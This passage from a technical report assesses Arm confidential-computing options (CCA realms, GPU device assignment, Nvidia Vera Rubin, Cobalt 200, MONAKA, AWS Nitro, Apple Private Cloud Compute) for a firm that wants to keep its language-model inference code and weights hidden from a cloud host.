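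That makes it risky to apply the 22% to a server. Even in the ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor executed about 5% of all instructions during a calculation with no input or output, which suggests that interrupts came often compared with the work done between them. A fast server core would do much more of the calculation between two timer ticks, so the firmware's share would shrink. But the simulator leaves out the time that memory encryption and granule checks take. The true figure could therefore be lower or higher, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

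The start-up results are consistent with the estimate for the firm. Starting a realm took roughly 10 to 20 times as many instructions as starting an ordinary virtual machine, and shutting one down took 7 to 36 times as many, because the RMM has to check and move each page. The researchers filled each virtual machine's memory before measuring inference, so the 17% to 22% inference overhead does not include this work.

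The basic arrangement comes from GuaranTEE, a 2024 framework from an overlapping team. In both designs, a user's device starts a realm from a public image, and the model's owner sends the model only after checking the attestation token. GuaranTEE ran one small model, also in Arm's simulator. The test shows that the steps work together, but it is not a guide to a server's speed.

The 2025 study also tried to measure how much hiding the weights protects training data. The researchers attacked two image classifiers to find out whether a given picture had been in the training data, first with access to the weights and then with access only to the answers. Without the weights, the attacker's success rate fell by an average of 8.3 percentage points, but results varied widely, and in one case it rose by 10.6 points. The researchers ran these attacks on an ordinary Intel machine, so they tested the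 effect of hiding the weights, not CCA itself. The attacks also do not measure the risk that someone could copy the model outright, which is the firm's main concern.

### Timings from ordinary Arm boards

A physical board gives actual times, but the boards in these experiments lacked CCA. For CAEC, Abdollahi and colleagues used a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small board with eight cores and 16 GB of memory. It ran OpenCCA, which splits the normal world in two and treats one part as the realm world. The monitor and RMM run as usual, but the processor performs no granule checks, so it cannot enforce the separation.

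Two realms cannot share private memory, so they have to encrypt data and exchange it through normal memory. CAEC changes the RMM so that realms that have attested each other can share memory the hypervisor cannot read. In one test, GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, ran in a realm with one virtual processor and answered ten questions. Each answer took 13.4 seconds on average, whether the model was in the realm's private memory or in shared memory.

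Sharing did not slow the model on that board. GPT-2 was not timed in an ordinary virtual machine, so the realm's own effect on speed can't be determined from this experiment.

A separate test of messages between realms is more informative about shared buffers. CAEC used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than sending encrypted messages through normal memory, but it performed no better than sending plaintext the same way, so almost all of the difference came from encryption. If a firm split its service into a secret realm and a public realm that customers could inspect, most of the overhead would therefore come from encrypting the traffic between them.

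CAEC also saves memory. Three realms needed 7,800 MB in total when each held its own copy of a 1.9 GB Llama model, and 4,330 MB when they shared one copy. Savings across the tests ranged from 16.6% to 44.4%. If the firm ran three realms on one server, sharing could save the memory used by two copies of its model, or 32 GB. But to use CAEC, the firm would have to persuade the operator to install a non-standard RMM with 1,825 extra lines of code, then approve that RMM's hash.

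Planes, the alternative on Arm's roadmap, can share memory within a single realm. But the number of planes is fixed when the realm starts, and all of them have to trust the first one. These limits are acceptable if the firm owns every part, but not if two companies want to share a model without trusting each other.

Huang and colleagues compared TrustZone with CCA on a Juno R2 development board, using four cores at 950 MHz. They adapted Arm's CCA software to run in the normal world, much as OpenCCA does. They did not test any language models.

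World switches take longer with CCA than with OP-TEE, because the monitor has to save the registers of both EL1 and EL2 instead of only those of EL1. The extra time made little difference in calculations that fitted in the processor's cache. In tests that used much more memory than the cache holds, TrustZone was slightly faster on average, because its programs need only one stage of address translation.

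CCA was much faster than OP-TEE at reading a small file, decrypting and hashing it, and writing back an encrypted result. OP-TEE has to fetch each file through a program in the normal world, while a realm can use an ordinary virtual disk. This suggests that a realm would load encrypted weights more efficiently than a trusted application, even if the secure world had enough memory for them. The study is less useful for estimating a realm's overhead relative to an ordinary virtual machine, because its baseline was TrustZone. It also omits the overhead of granule checks and memory encryption.

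Vera has the real hardware, and Nvidia promises "near-native performance" in protected mode, but the security section of its platform description gives no percentage, model or baseline. The firm running the inference code can get a better answer by testing its own program in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine on the same server, with the same number of cores and the same page size. It should measure the speed for one customer and for many, the time to the first token and the start-up time. To measure how much memory encryption slows the program, it would also need a run with encryption off for ordinary memory, if the operator can provide that.

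### Why a realm does not cover a GPU

Many companies run language models on GPUs because GPUs are much faster than CPUs. According to Nvidia, its Rubin GPU has up to 288 GB of its own memory and reads it at up to 22 TB per second. At that speed, the firm's model would generate at most 1,375 tokens per second for one customer, about 18 times the limit on the Vera processor.

But the GPU's memory is outside the realm. Forough and colleagues point out that a system with processor-centred protection can use a GPU but cannot protect data in the GPU's memory.

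Basic RME also blocks the GPU from realm memory. To use an ordinary GPU, the firm's realm would have to put the weights in a shared buffer in plaintext, because the GPU could not decrypt them. The host could then copy the model from the buffer without accessing the realm.

The serving program's own logic could still stay secret. A firm that wants to protect its method of queuing requests could keep that code in the realm and send only calculations to an unprotected GPU. The host would see the weights, the prompts, the programs that run on the GPU and the order in which the realm starts them. An engineer who studied that order might work out much of the queuing method.

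Another idea is to keep only the model's most sensitive layers in the protected environment. Abdollahi and colleagues reject this in their on-device study, citing work by Zhang and colleagues on partial protection. An attacker who has some of the weights can combine them with public models and similar datasets to learn about the training data. Partial protection would also expose most of a model that the firm wants nobody to copy.

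The GPU therefore needs its own protection. On Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, according to Red Hat (2026), a component inside the chip checks that the firmware is authentic before the operating system can communicate with the GPU, and the GPU can attest to its identity. The GPU must also block the host from accessing its memory while it holds a tenant's data.

On Hopper, data travels encrypted between the protected virtual machine and the GPU through a bounce buffer, according to Nvidia's release notes. The processor encrypts the firm's weights, the host's memory briefly holds the encrypted copy, and the GPU decrypts it. The weights go through this process only once, but a program that keeps moving conversations' working data between the processor and the GPU would repeat it for each transfer.

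In principle, a realm could use a Hopper GPU in the same way, but version 1.0.0 of Nvidia's list of supported platforms for confidential containers includes only AMD and Intel processors.

### Device assignment

Device assignment gives a device direct access to realm memory, so data no longer has to pass through a bounce buffer. Arm recommends it when a physical device needs hardware isolation and attestation. Ordinary shared buffers are enough for a virtual disk or network card that handles only encrypted data.

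The realm has to know that it is dealing with a genuine GPU and that the host cannot change the GPU's settings afterwards. A standard for devices on PCIe, the usual connection between a processor and its expansion cards, covers this. It is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). For the firm, the process would look like this:

1. The hypervisor picks a free GPU and configures it for the realm. The GPU's interface is still unlocked, so the realm sends it no secrets.
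2. The realm obtains the GPU's certificate and signed measurements of its firmware. The host carries these messages but can't forge the signatures.
3. The processor and the GPU agree on keys and start encrypting the link between them.
4. The GPU locks its configuration and reports it. The realm checks, for example, that the GPU's registers appear at the expected addresses.
5. If everything is in order, the realm accepts the GPU and allows it to access part of its memory. The GPU's interface enters the running state.
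6. If the host later changes a locked setting, the interface enters an error state and stops working for the realm.

On a PCIe link, the encryption in step 3 is called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). It defends against someone who puts a probe between the GPU and the processor. Unlike the minimum memory encryption that CCA requires, IDE also detects changed and replayed data. An observer can still see when data moves and roughly how much.

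The SMMU also has to distinguish between devices that belong to different tenants, which it cannot do with the granule protection table alone. Huang and colleagues describe an additional device permission table, which links devices to realms. If another tenant's GPU tries to read page 5,000, the SMMU blocks the read because the page is not part of that tenant's realm, but it allows the firm's own GPU to read the page.

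Accepting a GPU adds to the code that the firm has to trust. A flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose everything in the GPU and any realm memory the GPU can access. The GPU's driver, a large program, also runs inside the realm. The firm can limit the damage by giving the GPU access only to the memory that holds weights and working data, and keeping the disk key and queuing logic elsewhere.

### ACAI and CAGE

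Before hardware with device assignment existed, researchers looked for ways to connect accelerators to realms. ACAI, by Sridhara and colleagues, gives realms access to accelerators attached by PCIe. CAGE, by Wang and colleagues, extends CCA to GPUs that share the processor's main memory, as they do on phones. The granule protection table can cover such a GPU's data because the data never moves to separate memory. CAGE is therefore less relevant to a server whose GPUs have hundreds of gigabytes of their own memory.

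The ACAI and CAGE prototypes were both built on older Armv8 hardware. According to the on-device study by Abdollahi and colleagues, such hardware has no granule checks and its caches behave differently. Overheads measured on these prototypes reflect the extra software steps but can leave out much of what the hardware adds. ACAI and CAGE are therefore better evidence that realms can work with accelerators than of the overhead the firm would see from using one today.

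### Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems

Vera Rubin systems combine the Vera processor with Rubin GPUs. The largest, the NVL72, has 72 GPUs in one rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that Vera supports CCA with device assignment, which its predecessor, Grace, lacked. Vera also supports coherent device assignment, for devices that share a consistent view of memory with the processor.

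The coherent version matters because Vera and Rubin are connected mainly by Nvidia's own NVLink-C2C rather than PCIe. NVLink-C2C lets the GPU use the processor's memory as if it were part of its own, and it carries up to 0.9 TB per second each way. At that speed, the firm's 16 GB of weights would reach the GPU in about 18 milliseconds, far less time than it would take to read and decrypt the files.

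Nvidia lists a separate protection for each kind of connection:

| Connection | Protection | Firm's data that might cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | NVLink-C2C encryption | Weights, prompts and replies |
| Processor to processor | NVLink-C2C encryption | Memory of a realm that uses both processors |
| GPU to GPU | NVLink encryption | Partial results, if several GPUs share a model |
| Processor to PCIe devices | IDE | Traffic to an attested network card |

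TDISP establishes trust in the devices. A tenant can also use Nvidia's attestation service to compare the processors, GPUs, network cards, firmware and drivers with measurements that Nvidia supplies. The service can run on request over the internet, use saved results, or work in a data centre with no outside connection. Nvidia says the service also covers the running workload, but Nvidia cannot know the right hash for a secret serving program, so the firm would have to supply that hash and check it through its own key service.

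Nvidia describes the result as a single trusted execution environment for the whole rack, closed to other tenants and to the cloud provider. Several things that the firm would want to know are missing from this description:

- **Memory.** The list covers data on the links. It does not mention encryption of the GPU's own memory, or protection against tampering and replay in the processor's memory.
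- **Tampering on NVLink.** Nvidia names integrity protection for PCIe, but only encryption for NVLink and NVLink-C2C.
- **Sharing.** A trust domain that spans the rack suits a tenant who rents all 72 GPUs. Nvidia does not explain how the protection works for a firm that needs only one.
- **Firmware.** The security section names neither the RMM nor the party that signs it, and Nvidia's datasheet refers to "NVIDIA Confidential Computing" without mentioning CCA.

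The protections may exist despite these gaps. For example, CCA requires encryption of realm data in external memory, so Vera should have it. But the firm would need written answers, or the matching entries in an attestation token, before relying on the protections.

In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia also promises that customers can move a model into a protected environment without changing its code. This may be true of the model and most of the serving program, but the customer still has to write the loader, run the key service and decide which firmware to approve. A customer that uses a GPU also has to keep a second set of measurements up to date.

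### What the firm would run on the processor and on the GPU

The firm could run everything on the processor. The loader, the connections to customers, the request queue and the final choice of each token need little computing power and belong in the realm in any case. The model would fit easily, since Vera supports up to 1.5 TB of memory. Running everything there gives the smallest TCB, because the firm doesn't have to trust GPU firmware, a GPU driver or link encryption.

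A limit of 75 tokens per second may be enough for a few customers at a time. The firm could store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which would shrink the model to 4 GB and raise the limit to about 300 tokens per second, though the model's answers might get slightly worse.

Long prompts are a bigger obstacle. The model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes about 128 trillion operations. If the processor sustained 10 trillion operations per second, the customer would wait 13 seconds for the first word. A GPU that sustained 1,000 trillion would need 0.13 seconds. A service that summarises long documents, or has hundreds of customers at once, would therefore need an attested GPU.

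If the realm uses a GPU, the firm should use two disk keys, one for the serving program and one for the weights. The key service releases the first key after checking the realm's attestation token. The program then requests the GPU's evidence, checks it against the firm's list of approved firmware and completes the TDISP steps before requesting the second key. The key service can trust the program's report on the GPU because it has already verified the program's hash. If the operator assigns a GPU with old firmware, the program never gets the weights, and the firm can decide whether to wait for an update or serve customers from the processor at lower speed.

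## Which Arm servers hide code from the host, and from whom

"Supports Arm CCA" can mean that a chip contains the RME hardware, that the host's software can start realms on it, or that an operator rents out realms that customers can attest. A firm with secret inference code needs all three. As of December 2026, several chip makers have announced the hardware and developers have written most of the software, but there is little evidence that any cloud sells realms to the public.

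### Microsoft's Cobalt 200

Microsoft designed Cobalt 200 for its own cloud, Azure. Bilgin and Stemen state that the processor implements CCA, but this is the designer's own claim. Microsoft opened a preview of Cobalt 200 virtual machines in eight regions at its Build conference in 2026. According to Kishan (2026), in *Ignite 2026*, they were generally available to rent in 14 regions by 20 November, with 23 planned by the end of the year. A general-purpose machine with eight virtual processors has 32 GB of memory, enough for the firm's 16 GB model.

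The firm would probably get an ordinary virtual machine with encrypted memory. The preview announcement promises memory encryption by default but does not mention CCA or confidential virtual machines. This encryption stops a technician who removes a memory module from reading its contents. Unlike a realm, it does not keep out the hypervisor, which can still read the firm's weights in plaintext because the memory controller decrypts data for any software that requests it.

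Azure sells confidential virtual machines on other processors. A version of Microsoft's *About Azure confidential VMs* from about 2024 lists sizes whose names all begin with DC or EC, and describes attestation only for AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. That version predates Cobalt 200, so it may not reflect what Azure sells now. But the Cobalt 200 sizes in the preview have names such as Dpsv7 and Epsv7, and none begins with DC or EC. So there is no good evidence that Azure rents out realms on Cobalt 200. Until Microsoft documents a confidential Arm size and its attestation token, the firm should assume that the hypervisor can read its code.

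Cobalt 200 servers also contain a hardware security module, a protected component that stores keys and uses them on a program's behalf. The firm could keep a disk key there without exposing it to the hypervisor, but this would not protect the decrypted weights in ordinary memory.

Even without realms, it helps against side channels that each virtual processor is a full physical core with its own 3 MB cache. Another tenant's program cannot run on the same core at the same moment and measure how the firm's program uses it, but tenants still share the larger cache.

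If Microsoft starts selling realms on Cobalt 200, it will guarantee its own attestation, because it designed the chip and will also operate the servers.

### Nvidia's Vera and confidential bare metal

The closest thing to a confidential Arm server in a large cloud is a technology preview that Microsoft announced on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) describes "Confidential Bare Metal Instances" on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and calls them a first step toward future products.

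A bare-metal customer rents the physical machine and installs its own operating system, with no operator's hypervisor underneath. Microsoft's design puts the tenant's host operating system, serving software and model inside the trusted computing base and leaves the infrastructure operator outside. A realm, by contrast, does not have to trust the kernel that manages the server. On bare metal, the firm would control that kernel but would also have to secure it, since a bug there could expose everything.

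The operator can still reach a bare-metal machine. It can supply the UEFI firmware, which starts the operating system, and it manages the server remotely through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer. Microsoft puts both outside the trusted computing base. For the UEFI firmware, it uses a dynamic root of trust for measurement, which starts a new chain of measurements after the firmware has run, so the tenant does not need to trust what ran earlier.

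Microsoft planned a demonstration on a single node with four Rubin GPUs:

1. The node collects a platform token with measurements of its firmware, a tenant token with measurements of the host kernel, and a report from each GPU.
2. A small verifier checks the signatures, the challenges and the link between the two tokens.
3. The verifier compares the GPU measurements with Nvidia's known values and confirms that all four GPUs are in the confidential mode.
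4. vLLM, an open-source serving program, loads a model with 397 billion parameters, split across the four GPUs, and answers a request.

The evidence traces back to an Nvidia root certificate, which is an advantage over Cobalt 200 because Microsoft could not forge the evidence with its own keys. But the verifier in the demonstration runs locally, so the firm would still need to check the tokens from its own computer.

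The platform and tenant tokens resemble the two parts of a CCA token. However, Microsoft describes a measured host kernel, not a realm under an untrusted hypervisor, so the preview is not evidence that anyone can rent a realm on Vera. The preview is also a poor fit for a small model, because a node with four GPUs has up to 1,152 GB of GPU memory, 72 times what the firm's weights need.

An operator that buys its own Vera servers can run realms, but not with standard Linux. In late November 2026, Nvidia's *Platform Software Patches and Configurations Addendum* still listed more than 40 CCA patches that existed only in Nvidia's own version of the Linux 6.18 kernel. Nvidia names the standard kernel version in which it expects some unrelated patches to appear, but gives no such estimate for the CCA patches.

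One patch is titled "Always use 4k pages for realms". If it does what its title indicates, realms on Vera would have the slower address translation that comes with small pages. Another patch stops the host from reporting to realms how much processor time they have lost to other work. Ordinary virtual machines use that figure, but there is no reason to trust it inside a realm.

### MONAKA, Axion and Arm's own processor

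Fujitsu has described a more complete plan for realms than any other Arm server maker. Meunier reports that its 144-core MONAKA processor will offer realms, attestation and device assignment, with unique hardware-derived keys for each realm. Fujitsu designed the processor to run smaller language models without a GPU, which is close to what the firm wants to do. Fujitsu is also adapting OpenStack, KubeVirt and other open-source tools that small and medium-sized clouds use to manage their servers, so the chip maker and the operator would be separate companies.

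Nobody can rent a server with Fujitsu's MONAKA processor yet, and Fujitsu has planned to ship the chip in 2027. Fujitsu built the CCA software on simulators because the chip did not exist, so the software may need changes to work on the finished processor.

Customers have rented Google's Axion since 2024, but apparently only for ordinary virtual machines. The first Axion machines use Arm's Neoverse V2 cores, which lack RME, so no software update could add realms to them. Google's confidential virtual machines have run on AMD and Intel processors. Later Axion machines use newer cores, and a firm considering one would have to ask Google whether the chip includes RME and whether Google has enabled it.

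Arm (2026) introduced the AGI CPU, the first processor that Arm itself has put into production, in March. In October it showed production systems, including a liquid-cooled rack from Supermicro with 128 of the processors and a wider design with 336. These systems don't establish that the processor supports CCA, since they don't show that it has RME, that its firmware includes an RMM or that anyone rents out realms on it.

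Arm's security model for these systems guards a data centre against AI agents that misbehave, rather than hiding code from the host. The processors run the agents, while separate networking and storage processors "independently observe, govern, isolate and help protect them". A firm trying to keep its program secret would want to know how much the networking and storage processors can observe.

Huawei's Kunpeng servers have run virtCCA, a TrustZone design, in research tests, but these tests do not show that customers can rent such a service.

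### Linux as a guest and as a host

Linux can run as a guest inside a realm or as the host that creates realms. Support for each role is developed separately, and guest support is much further along.

Guest support entered the standard Linux kernel in version 6.13, released in January 2025. The patches, which LWN published during review, let a Linux guest get the size of its address space from the RMM, make it use shared buffers for devices, and add a driver for requesting attestation reports. The firm can therefore build its loader on a standard kernel.

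Host support belongs in KVM, the hypervisor inside Linux, and developers at Arm and elsewhere were still revising it throughout 2026. In July, Price posted the fifteenth version, with 37 patches that depended on a separate set of six. The sixteenth version, posted on 3 August, recombined the two sets into a series of 45 patches. The first 44 prepare for the last, which is titled "Enable realms to be created".

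Part of the delay comes from a change in the interface between the host and the RMM. Linux and the firmware must use the same version of this interface, and the developers decided to move to version 2.0 while Arm was still writing the specification. The fifteenth version of the Linux patches left out one change from the latest draft specification because Price expected Arm to reverse it.

The firmware was also moving away from version 1. In the first half of 2026, Mathew told TF-RMM developers that a setting in Trusted Firmware-A still selected version 1 by default, and that the developers would change the default once TF-RMM was ready. The setting also lets the monitor and the RMM detect at runtime that their builds don't match. The developers planned to keep a separate branch for version 1. By July, TF-RMM had merged most of what the Linux patches needed.

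Version 2.0 loads the starting image with a different command, so a tenant would probably have to recalculate the expected measurement of its loader before the operator switched to it.

In October 2026, the standard kernel accepted its first code for talking to RMM. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux Kernel Daily* (2026), a summary of changes to the kernel, lists "initial Arm RMM support" among those of 20 and 21 October. The description fits the six preparatory patches, which Price's *Add RMM v2.0 support* lists by title:

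| Patch | What it adds to Linux |
|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions of the calls to the RMM |
| 2 | Functions for making those calls |
| 3 | A check at startup for a compatible RMM |
| 4 | A setting that matches the RMM's granule size to the host's page size |
| 5 | Support for long commands that pause or ask for more memory |
| 6 | Preparation of the granule protection table |

The sixth patch is there because the firmware may have to create new lower-level tables when granules change worlds, according to Price.

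None of the six patches can create a realm, load an image into it or run its virtual processors. The other 39 patches in the August version do that. If the October merge was this base set, as seems very likely, standard Linux can now find and configure an RMM but cannot yet host a realm. Nvidia's November list is only weak evidence for this, because it also lists older copies of the basic definitions as missing from standard Linux and so may be out of date.

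Even this groundwork had not reached a finished release by early December. Torvalds (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, announced the second test version of the next kernel on 8 November. A kernel normally goes through at least seven weekly test versions, so the final release should come no earlier than about 20 December. Many operators prefer kernels with long-term support, and sk (2026), in *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC1 is Officially Released*, reports a plan to make 7.3 the next long-term kernel. Operators that stay on 7.3 would have to add the RMM code themselves.

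KVM also needs a program, usually QEMU, to set up each virtual machine. *Add Realm support to QEMU-VMM* (Poirier, 2026), posted in July, is a first draft that provides the minimum needed to start a realm. Poirier tested it on an emulated server and left out device assignment. QEMU normally puts random values in the hardware description it gives the guest. In a realm, that description can be part of the measured image, so the random values would change the measurement at every start. The draft removes them because attestation depends on a consistent measurement.

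All this matters most to operators that use KVM, including the smaller clouds that Fujitsu hopes to supply. It does not explain the lack of realms on Cobalt 200, since Azure has its own hypervisor.

### AWS Graviton and the Nitro hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells more Arm computing than almost anyone, on Graviton processors that it designs itself. It promises to keep its own staff away from customers' data, but it does not use realms to do this.

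AWS's Nitro System moves networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards, leaving only a small hypervisor on the processor to divide up memory and cores. According to AWS, the hypervisor has no login, and no command its engineers can send to a server lets them read a customer's memory. Graviton processors since the second generation also encrypt their memory. AWS has put the promise about staff access into its terms of service. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine that promise.

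An ordinary Graviton instance thus hides the firm's code from administrators, unlike an ordinary server, but not from the hypervisor. AWS could install a hypervisor version that reads the firm's memory. A design review makes it more credible that the current version doesn't, but the firm cannot tell from the review what is running on a given day.

Nitro Enclaves add attestation. A customer takes some processor cores and memory from its own instance and starts a second, isolated virtual machine with them. The enclave has no disk, no network connection and no login, and communicates only with the instance that started it. The firm could load its secret program much as it would in a realm:

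1. The firm's instance starts an enclave from an image that contains only a loader. Anyone who controls the instance can read the image.
2. The loader creates a temporary key pair and asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that includes the public key and the hash of the image.
3. The loader sends the document through the instance to a key service, either AWS's or the firm's own.
4. The service checks the signature and the hash, and encrypts the disk key so that only the enclave can open it.
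5. The loader receives the encrypted program and weights through the instance and decrypts them in the enclave's memory.

The firm can run its own secret inference code in an enclave on Graviton today, but only on the CPU, because enclaves cannot use GPUs. The enclave mainly isolates the code from the firm's own instance, so an intruder who takes over that instance, or a dishonest administrator at the firm, cannot read it. The Nitro hypervisor enforces this isolation, and AWS signs the document that describes it. If "the host" includes the hypervisor, an enclave does not hide code from the host.

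AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine in December 2025 with its Graviton5 processor. This small component, written in Rust, takes over isolating virtual machines from each other, so the rest of the hypervisor no longer needs access to their memory. AWS used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the engine isolates the machines, and said it would let customers examine the code and the proofs.

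The work is divided almost as it is in CCA. The engine is also better supported by mathematical proofs than the RMM on a typical server would be, because TF-RMM has changed so much since researchers verified the prototype. But the firm still needs evidence that its server is running the proven code. AWS designs the processor, writes the engine and would sign that evidence, so the engine may be enough for a firm worried about hackers or rogue employees, but not for one worried about AWS itself.

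### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple opened Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on servers with its own Arm processors, to answer requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. To hide users' prompts from everyone, including its own staff, Apple locked down the whole server instead of protecting one virtual machine on it.

The servers run a reduced version of Apple's operating system that accepts only code approved in advance. It has no remote login and no general-purpose logging, so an engineer fixing a fault cannot open a session to inspect the server. The software deletes each request after answering it, and the keys for stored data change at each restart. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer one person's requests to a compromised server.

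Apple publishes the measurements of each software release in a public log that it cannot alter without detection. A user's device encrypts its request to the keys of particular servers, and only if their attested software matches an entry in the log. Apple also publishes the software images, source code for some security components, and a virtual version of the server that researchers can run on a Mac. It offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

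This is better evidence than most cloud providers give, because outsiders can look for a back door in the software that handles the prompts. They still have to trust Apple about the hardware. Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys and runs the servers, so it could forge an attestation without another company's help, though it has an outside observer watch part of the hardware checks.

The firm cannot run its serving program on Private Cloud Compute, because Apple built it for its own services and does not rent out the servers. Copying Apple's method would also defeat the firm's aim of hiding its code, since users trust the service because researchers can inspect all the software that runs on it. The firm could adopt individual measures, such as removing remote logins and general logging from its realm, without publishing its code.

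The table compares the platforms by what a customer could use or verify in December 2026. "By design" marks protections that a maker has described but no public service is known to offer.

| Platform | Who cannot read the customer's code | Evidence for the customer | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt 200, ordinary virtual machine | Other tenants; a thief with a memory module | Microsoft's description | General, in 14 Azure regions |
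| Cobalt 200, realm | By design: the hypervisor and host operating system | CCA token, with Microsoft as chip designer and operator | No known offer |
| Vera Rubin, confidential bare metal | The infrastructure operator | Tokens and GPU reports that trace back to Nvidia | Technology preview on Azure |
| Vera, realm | By design: the hypervisor and host operating system | CCA token | Needs Nvidia's modified Linux; no known public offer |
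| MONAKA, realm | By design: the hypervisor and host operating system | CCA token | Planned for 2027 |
| Axion, ordinary virtual machine | Other tenants | Google's description | General; no known realm offer |
| Arm AGI CPU | Not established | Not established | Production systems; no known realm offer |
| Graviton, ordinary instance | Other tenants and AWS staff, but not the hypervisor | AWS's terms and an outside design review | General |
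| Graviton, Nitro Enclave | Also the customer's own instance and its administrators, but not the hypervisor | Document signed by AWS | General, without GPUs |
| Graviton5, Nitro Isolation Engine | Also most of the hypervisor | AWS's proofs | Announced in December 2025 |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Not applicable: hides users' prompts from Apple's staff | Attestation, a public log and published software | Apple's own services only |
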